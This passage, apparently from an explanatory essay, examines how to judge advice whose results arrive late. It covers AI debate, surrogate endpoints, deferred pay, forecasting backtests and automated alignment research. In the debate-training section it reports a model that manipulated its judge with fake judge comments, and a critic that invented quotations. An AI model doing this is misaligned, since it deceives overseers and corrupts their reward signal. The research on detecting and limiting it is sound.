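Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. In three of five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when a critic also argued than when only the model that wrote the answer did, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

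In the other two pairings, the critic was about as likely as the judge to misjudge an answer, and the judge summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense for human advice too. A second opinion is of little use if the second doctor knows no more than the patient, or if the patient never checks what either doctor says.

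The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. Training a model can make its judge less reliable, as RLHF did to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. So in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They withheld the correct answers and used them to measure what the model had learned.

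Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. When the researchers also trained it to act as a critic, with a reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The lasting accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

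The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote long critiques that won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to at most 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also warn that judges may find it much harder to recognise a sound argument on subjects less clear-cut than mathematics.

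### Small errors add up

A conclusion that needs ten correct sub-answers can easily fail. A judge who gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. With a hundred sub-answers, that falls to about 0.6%.

A principal can reduce these errors by giving each sub-question to several judges. If three judges vote, and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time and gets all ten sub-answers right 93% of the time. Ought planned to use such votes. But voting removes only errors that judges make independently, and the participants in the film experiment often made the same ones, tending to believe claims in general. Under one rule that Ought examined, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing.

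Debate largely avoids accumulating errors, because the judge rules only on the claim the debaters contest. However, a false argument will win if the opponent can't find the flaw in it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

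A dishonest debater could claim that a large composite number is prime, split the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say that none contains a factor. At least one of these sub-claims must be false, but the honest opponent doesn't know which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater splits it into ten smaller ones, and this repeats until a range is small enough for the judge to check. That range will almost certainly contain no factor, so the judge will decide in favour of the dishonest debater.

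Long-term plans could have the same weakness. An adviser might present a business plan that depends on a hundred assumptions about the next twenty years, each of them reasonable. A sceptic may know that such plans usually fail without being able to say which assumption will prove wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, *prover-estimator debate*. The prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick a sub-claim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and the prover's reward depends on the size of the error.

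If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw the same way again, the estimate will be off by at most 0.01 in the next round. She therefore gains very little from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

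The proof that honesty wins requires the honest prover to know the answers to her own sub-claims, and human judgement to be correct on the simplest ones. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small errors in the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

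where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning that conclusion would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 5% chance of error in each can add up to a 50% chance that one of them fails.

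Fragile arguments also give a weaker signal for training. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims at each level. It is multiplied by 512 with three sub-claims and by more than a billion with ten.

The rules reject an unstable argument even when it is true. This is the safer mistake, but it could rule out many correct plans that depend on a long chain of conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. The July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

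### Judgements that may not divide

Some judgements may depend on seeing all the evidence at once. In the film experiment, judges wrongly rejected twelve true claims, and Ought found that the evidence for half of them was too indirect or ambiguous for a short argument. One review described how a woman puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her novel. A reader can tell from the whole paragraph that the reviewer likes the film, but not from any single sentence. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases.

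Engineering work can be hard to divide for a similar reason. The best fix for a weak sensor may be better software or a less demanding specification, and three specialists who each see only their own part could all miss it.

AI judges could ease this problem because each could read the whole review or the full design, and they could answer far more sub-questions than Ought's volunteers and contractors. But even with perfect answers about the risks, costs and benefits of eye surgery, the patient still has to weigh them against one another. Nobody can divide that judgement into facts to check, and he may not know how much glare at night bothers him until he has lived with it.

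### What this does about delay

Factored evaluation and debate can test whether an argument about the future is sound on present evidence, but they can't shorten the wait for a result. A critic might point out that a clinical trial followed its patients for only two years, or that an estimate of savings leaves out the cost of check-ups. Debaters can also cite long-term results from earlier cases, such as the eyesight of people who had the operation ten years ago, although surgeons may have changed their technique since then.

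The judge's verdict is therefore still a form of immediate approval, though a better informed one. In all these experiments, the researchers knew when debate had helped because they already had a way to tell which answers were right. Someone who uses debate to choose a twenty-year plan has no such check, and might find the arguments more convincing over the years without knowing whether they had become more accurate.

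Even a perfect judge is limited by the evidence available when he judges. Suppose the best possible forecast from that evidence is right 70% of the time. A flawless debate would lead the judge to that forecast every time, but he would still be wrong in 30% of cases, and he could learn which ones only from the later outcomes.

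## Can the later verdict be predicted, or waited for?

A principal who must judge advice today can use only today's evidence, but better evidence often arrives well before the final result. The eye-surgery patient, for example, can have their sight tested after a month. A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Medical researchers rely on surrogates such as tumour size and blood pressure because a trial that measures deaths usually needs more patients or more years.

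### What a surrogate has to do

An early measurement can correlate with the later outcome and still mislead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter requirement, which is that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check:

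risk of death, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate alone

Once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate measure has changed over time, learning which drug the patient took must not alter the doctor's estimate of the risk. The surrogate must also provide some information about that risk.

The condition fails if a treatment also affects survival in ways that don't involve the surrogate. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours but is also toxic enough to kill, judging it by tumour size overstates its benefit. A measurement can therefore be a valid surrogate for some treatments and not for others. Blood pressure might be suitable for comparing drugs that lower it, but Prentice thinks it is unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

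Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considers judging breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying of the disease. It must also be strict enough that screening makes no further difference to the risk for women with an advanced cancer. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

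The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a reasonable surrogate can fail. People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, which meant it worked by the surrogate measure, and then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo.

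NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disordered heart rhythms, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs evidently affected survival in a way that the count of extra heartbeats didn't reflect, and the researchers could not say how.

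Doctors can also read too much into CAST. The later review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that they applied its result from people who had had a heart attack within the past two years to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom the trial provided no direct evidence.

### Combining several early measurements

A treatment is less likely to bypass several measurements than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them as follows.

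1. Find older records that contain both the early measurements and the later outcome.
2. Use them to estimate the later outcome to expect from each combination of early measurements. This expected value is the *surrogate index*.
3. Work out the index for everyone in the new trial from their early measurements.
4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

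For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the older records, each extra maths point went with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted increase in the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

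The prediction is right only under three assumptions. The new trial must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must satisfy Prentice's condition. And the link between early measurements and later outcome must be the same in the new trial as in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

Prentice's condition can fail even if the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. People with plenty of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so an index built from ordinary records will attribute next year's use to this week's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such a hidden common cause leads to overestimating long-term effects, and that a change might even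 raise early use while driving people away later.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and had nine years of data on them. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data, built an index from 13,725 people at three other sites, and used it to predict the programme's effect on employment in Riverside. The programme had actually raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

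| Early data used | Prediction if the early effect simply lasts | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could get, so the programme's effect was large at first but later faded. The index allowed for this because people at the other sites who found work early hadn't always kept it. Its estimate from a year and a half of data was very close to the effect observed over nine years.

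However, an official who had only the early data couldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. The prediction also depended heavily on its assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The comparability assumption failed a direct test, because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with similar early records. The prediction may have remained accurate because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

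Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A new job-training programme could then use a tested index, but someone must first wait for the long-term results of enough older programmes.

Online companies have more chances to make such checks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes that help in a short experiment seldom do harm in a longer one. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months 95% of the time. It was often hard to find a better surrogate than the simplest one, an early measurement of the outcome the company cares about.

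The exceptions often involved the quality of what users saw. Facebook switched off some of its rules against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but had more than recovered by three months.

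For these companies, "long term" usually means months, and they have run few long experiments, mostly on changes they already thought promising. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment.

### When someone is paid to raise the index

Riverside's staff didn't know that economists would later calculate an index from their clients' first six quarters. If the county had paid them by that index, they could have raised it just as much by finding clients subsidised jobs that ended after eighteen months as by finding them lasting work. They could also have used its formula to see which quarters to concentrate on.

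An index that predicts well can therefore fail once it determines somebody's pay, because the reward changes how people produce the early measurements. In Prentice's terms, each new way of raising the index is a new treatment, and nobody has checked whether the surrogate is valid for it. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising clicks, which may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. One expert at the workshop described a similar trick, in which a company finds that people who use its product on day 7 tend to be using it on day 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days.

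Adding measurements to an index makes it harder to game. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks but doesn't keep people on the seller's website, so it scores lower on an index that also includes time on the site. But an agent will look for whichever measurement is easiest to raise, and the principal can't correct the index until the later outcomes of the new behaviour are known.

A surrogate index is safer when a principal uses it to choose between options that nobody designed to score well on it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. Subscribers didn't know the index existed, so they couldn't try to influence it. After the first month, its estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing subscribers by their first few months' revenue was not detectably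 better than the newspaper's existing practice.

### Predicting what people would say after more thought

Sometimes a principal's first verdict is poor because he hasn't had time to think or look things up. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for a video lecture. Clicks and likes show viewers' quick impressions, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who spent five hours checking the lecturer's sources. Such *slow judgments* are too expensive to collect by the million, so the researchers tried to predict them from a few slow judgments and many quick ones.

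More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they estimated the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, and could revise their answer after another minute and again after three more. In the other, they judged claims by American politicians, and had up to eight minutes in total and the use of a search engine.

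The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments and asked several algorithms to predict them. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probability. On the estimation task, predicting 50% every time gave an error of 0.138, and the best algorithm reduced this to 0.098. With about 97% of the slow judgments removed from the training data, the best error was 0.112, so quick judgments and a few slow ones still provided about two-thirds of the improvement.

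Evans and colleagues considered the dataset of quick and slow judgments a failure, because the slow judgments were only slightly more accurate than the quick ones, which left little for an algorithm to learn about the difference. The algorithm with the lowest error on the full data relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It would have been useless for a question that nobody had answered yet. The researchers also tried language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models mostly memorised the training data.

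The project was a step towards training AI on people's considered approval. Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment* describe an agent that takes the action people would approve of most after slow judgment. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects this to a plan to train fast AI systems to imitate human judgments that keep improving with assistance. Ought later closed the website that collected the data and focused on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

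Language models have since become good enough to do much of the slow thinking. Some reward models now write out principles and criticisms before they score an answer. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) that combining several attempts by the model improved these scores. This is a cheaper way to get a considered verdict than paying people to deliberate, but further deliberation can't reveal results that haven't happened yet.

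### Asking users again

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking for a rating. A developer can also ask for the rating after the user has acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to do this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. When someone talks to a chatbot about a subject such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension asks for a rating. If a related email, such as a booking confirmation, arrives later, the extension shows them the original conversation and asks them to rate it again. It also asks permission to collect their browsing history between the two ratings.

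Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the conversations, falling in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

The study shows that people's ratings can change within two days, but not how much they typically change. The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045) and was one of five changes the researchers tested. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the result was not significant (p = 0.068), perhaps because only a few people made those changes. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also have made participants more critical, and one said it had.

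An email is a rough sign that something has happened. Most of the conversations were about homework, where results come quickly, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short for decisions about careers or money. They also did not measure whether the advice had objectively worked, so a later rating could reflect hindsight bias. Still, a developer could ask for second ratings on a far larger scale. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages written by Claude, which suggests that the answers would be informative.

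### Making the agent wait

A principal who can't predict the result can hold back some of the pay until the result is known. Companies often pay managers partly in shares or options that *vest* after several years, so the manager can't sell or use them before then. A *clawback* lets a company recover pay if, for example, the accounts that justified it turn out to be wrong. In Stein's model, a manager who sells fewer shares in the near future has less reason to inflate today's earnings.

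The best evidence comes from changes in when managers can sell their shares. Companies fix vesting dates years in advance, so the dates have little to do with a company's current opportunities. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that investment grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares and options were about to vest. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) studied hundreds of American companies that let executives' options vest early to avoid the effects of a new accounting rule. When the rule took effect for a company depended on when its financial year ended, which was close to random. Companies that brought vesting forward cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings.

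Both studies show that managers become more short-sighted when they can sell sooner. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines the opposite change by comparing companies whose shareholders narrowly passed or narrowly rejected proposals for long-term executive pay. The companies that passed them later performed better and invested more in innovation. The comparison is fair because chance largely decides such close votes, though the companies that have them may not be typical.

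Clawbacks have a more mixed record because they usually cover only misstated accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers manipulated the accounts less but made more cuts to spending such as research, which also raised earnings but which the clawbacks didn't cover. Profits rose at first, then fell back after about three years.

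Deferring pay is also expensive. A manager who discounts the future by 10% a year values a dollar paid in five years at 62 cents, so the company must promise $1.61 to replace a dollar paid today. For a ten-year delay it must promise $2.59, plus any compensation for the risk that other people's decisions will spoil the result. Most share awards vest within about five years, and after that the manager can sell whether or not the important results have arrived.

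Holding money in reserve does not influence an AI model, but its developer can delay the training signal until the results are known. However, a model trained today on the results of advice from 2021 learns from questions and answers of that time, and the developer will already have replaced the model that gave the advice.

### Following up one task in twenty

Following up every task can cost too much even for a patient principal. Suppose that she chooses 5% of tasks at random after the work is done, waits for their results, and rewards the agent with 20 times each result. She pays nothing for the others. The agent's expected reward for a task is

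0.05 × 20 × result = result

which is what he would get if she followed up everything. He can't save his effort for the tasks that count, because nobody knows in advance which those will be.

The reward varies much more, however. Its variance for a single task is

20 × average of (result²) − (average result)²

If an adviser's answers are right 60% of the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this variance is 12 − 0.36 = 11.64. It would be 0.24 if the principal followed up every answer, so random follow-up makes it about 48 times as large. An adviser who answers 20 questions has a 36% chance of earning nothing, however good his answers are. Over 1,000 questions, his expected total is 600 either way, but random follow-up raises the standard deviation from about 15 to 108. A human agent will want extra pay for bearing that risk, and an AI model will need many more examples to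 learn the same thing.

Random follow-up also slows the search for good advisers. Distinguishing an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a guesser took 153 results. If the principal follows up on a random 5% of tasks, getting that many results takes about 3,060 tasks.

She can reduce the variance by paying for a quick rating at once and correcting it later:

reward = rating + 20 × (result − rating), with the second part only for tasks she follows up

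The expected reward still equals the result. Quick approval is useful because it reduces the variance, which falls from 11.64 to 4.04 if the rating is right 80% of the time. An agent who flatters his way to a higher rating gains nothing on average, because the corrections cancel his initial gain.

The corrections can be severe, though. If an adviser's answer gets a rating of 1 and the principal later checks it and finds it wrong, the adviser ends up with 1 − 20 = −19. Few human advisers could pay such a debt, and one who has retired or gone bankrupt won't pay it. A developer can give an AI model a negative reward without this problem. In either case, the first corrections to a five-year forecast still arrive after five years.

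### Questions whose answers are already known

Developers don't have to wait for an outcome that has already happened. In 2026, a developer can ask an AI model whether a country will enter recession by the end of 2023, give it only information from before that date, and score the forecast immediately. Thousands of such questions can provide the quick, plentiful feedback that forecasting normally lacks. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model this way, and it forecast about as accurately as much larger ones.

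The test works only if the model doesn't already know the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares when a question was settled with when the model's training data end. If the question was settled first, the model may remember the answer. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 70% of the questions whose answers it doesn't know, but remembers the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, and its developer may mistake the extra six points for better judgement. If the developer also trains the model on these questions, training will reinforce remembering.

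Telling the model to forget later events doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model's forecasts may still benefit from knowing about later events even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method, which splits the model's reasoning into single claims, checks when each became known, and has the model try again if any came too late. That should catch later facts that appear in the written reasoning, but not knowledge that affects the forecast without being written down.

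Search engines leak answers too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled questions each and found, across more than 70,000 pages, that later information routinely got through. A leak can also be subtle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how America's Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

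The choice of questions can give away answers even to a model that knows nothing about later events. If a test from 2026 already has an answer to "Will this company go bankrupt before 2040?", the answer must be yes. Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports have a similar bias, because they concern things that turned out to be newsworthy.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by using only questions settled after the model's training data end, and by collecting the questions and background documents in advance. But if the data end in January 2026, a test completed in December 2026 can only cover forecasts of less than a year. A developer could test ten-year forecasts by training a model only on text from before 2016, but the model would have much less to learn from, and a single later document could invalidate the test. For the models people use today, a clean test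 of ten-year forecasts can't be complete until the mid-2030s.

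## Can research that pays off slowly be handed to AI?

Developers who want AI to help with long-term problems are unlikely to wait until the mid-2030s for a clean test of ten-year forecasts. They already use it on one such problem, *alignment*, which means making AI systems try to do what people want. Some alignment research gives results within a day. For example, researchers can train a small model with a new method and measure whether the method makes it less sycophantic. Other results depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet. A method for keeping a far more capable model honest might look sound for years, and its first real test would come when that model was already in use and able to do serious harm.

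Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks developers should try hard to hand this research to AI anyway. Working out how to build AI far more capable than people may take a lot of work, and human researchers could run out of time if AI speeds up the rest of the field. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The alignment researcher Jan Leike called this an "alignment MVP" in 2022, after the business term "minimum viable product". People could keep checking the AI's work, so the plan depends heavily on how well they can check it.

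### Is it easier to check work than to do it?

Leike holds that evaluating work is easier than producing it. The best examples come from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that mathematicians spent decades looking for. If the same is true of alignment research, people could supervise AI systems that are much better researchers than they are.

John Wentworth denies that checking work is generally easier than doing it. He expected to find many hidden flaws in his refrigerator. To find such flaws, a buyer needs to know much of what a good designer knows.

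Much of this disagreement depends on what the evaluation has to establish. One flaw is enough to show that a piece of work is bad, and a critic can often find one without being able to do better work. To show that the work is good, the critic has to rule out every serious flaw, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A proof checker can do this because the rules of logic determine which steps are allowed, but no such rules exist for an argument that a future AI system will be safe. Leike's claim is therefore more convincing about rejecting bad alignment research than about approving good research, and a developer who wants to act on the research has to do both.

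Checking research can also be too hard even when it is easier than producing it. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary people who do small paid tasks online could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI help.

### One task that experiments can check and one that they can't

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, experiments and proofs settle little, so people mostly have to rely on thinking. He believes humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in this kind of research. He thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part.

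Reducing sycophancy is a task of this kind. Researchers can ask a model questions with known answers while a user insists on a wrong answer, train the model, and ask again. They can then try questions that the training method's designer never saw. With a small model, this takes less than a day. The tests may still miss flaws, such as contradicting everyone or giving in only after a long argument. But anyone who suspects either flaw can quickly test for it, so the hidden flaws Wentworth describes do limited damage here.

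In one conceptual task, researchers might have to decide how far a model's passing a thousand honesty tests shows that its much more capable successor will be honest when it could gain by lying. They can study how honesty changed across earlier models, but must then judge whether the trend will continue in a model that understands things its examiners don't. Two experienced researchers could read the same essay on this question and still disagree years later. A critic may notice a possibility that the essay ignores, but he can't tell how many others he has missed too. Wentworth's position fits this task better than Leike's.

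The boundary between the two kinds of work isn't sharp. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong objected that normal science relies on conceptual work too. The commenter had found very different numbers for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Someone has to work out what each experiment actually measured before the numbers are useful. This is a fair point, but a biologist can usually test that interpretation with another experiment.

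Carlsmith proposes to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. AIs could run many experiments on whether AI assistance makes people better judges, or on how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. People could then evaluate an essay about future models both by examining its arguments and by studying the AI that wrote it. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve these evaluation problems, since many profitable tasks are hard to evaluate, but Carlsmith worries that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

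### How well AI agents do research now

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Longer tasks needed more help. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

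Engineers can usually tell within hours or days that a training run has gone wrong, and they can quickly check code that serves models by running it. Yet agents did far worse at the serving code, so quick feedback doesn't make a task easy, although it does help people find failures sooner. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably kept back many that they expected agents to fail.

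Choosing which experiment to run takes more judgement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a model on. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

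Scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scores, and how they were calculated, from the models. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54, and a still older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts could also see their scores, and might have done worse without them. But one would expect such drops if part of the models' skill is making good use of quick feedback.

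Models were worse than experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no fundamentally new component in the 540 model solutions they classified, or in the experts' solutions. The tests did not cover choosing a problem worth solving, which is an important part of research judgement.

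### AI agents that work on alignment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents tasks that experiments can check. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five tests. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

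The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

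All ten failures already had tests. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, because each attempt will take much longer to score. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

A high score on a quick test may also be worth little later. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for the problem of people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score was

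performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible figure is 80%, a score of 0.23 means 64.6% and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

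The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system. It improved results by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they didn't apply the method well, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents practised on. This check came soon after the original work, but for a method meant for much more capable models, it could come years later.

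Agents have done worse without a score to improve. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out whole projects and wrote papers about them, and both papers deserved rejection. The agents' own reviews listed many of the same limitations as the human experts' reviews, but the agents didn't rethink their data or methods when criticised. This seems to support Leike, since the agents could recognise faults that they couldn't fix, but two bad papers can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

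### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong rather than merely uncertain. Training an agent on reviewers' approval of such work teaches it to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could lead people to release a dangerous system even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research.

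Scientists in other fields also accept wrong ideas, but they usually find out. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and gave the idea up after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because they might not discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic until a system has been released on the basis of it.

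Sound papers can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. Ten papers might each support the view that a new model is safe, and each might have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Papers written by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine such evidence.

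The argument gives developers a good reason not to become more confident simply because AI agents have produced more papers. However, it is not based on a count of undetected errors, and human researchers share assumptions too.

### When is an imperfect agent worth using?

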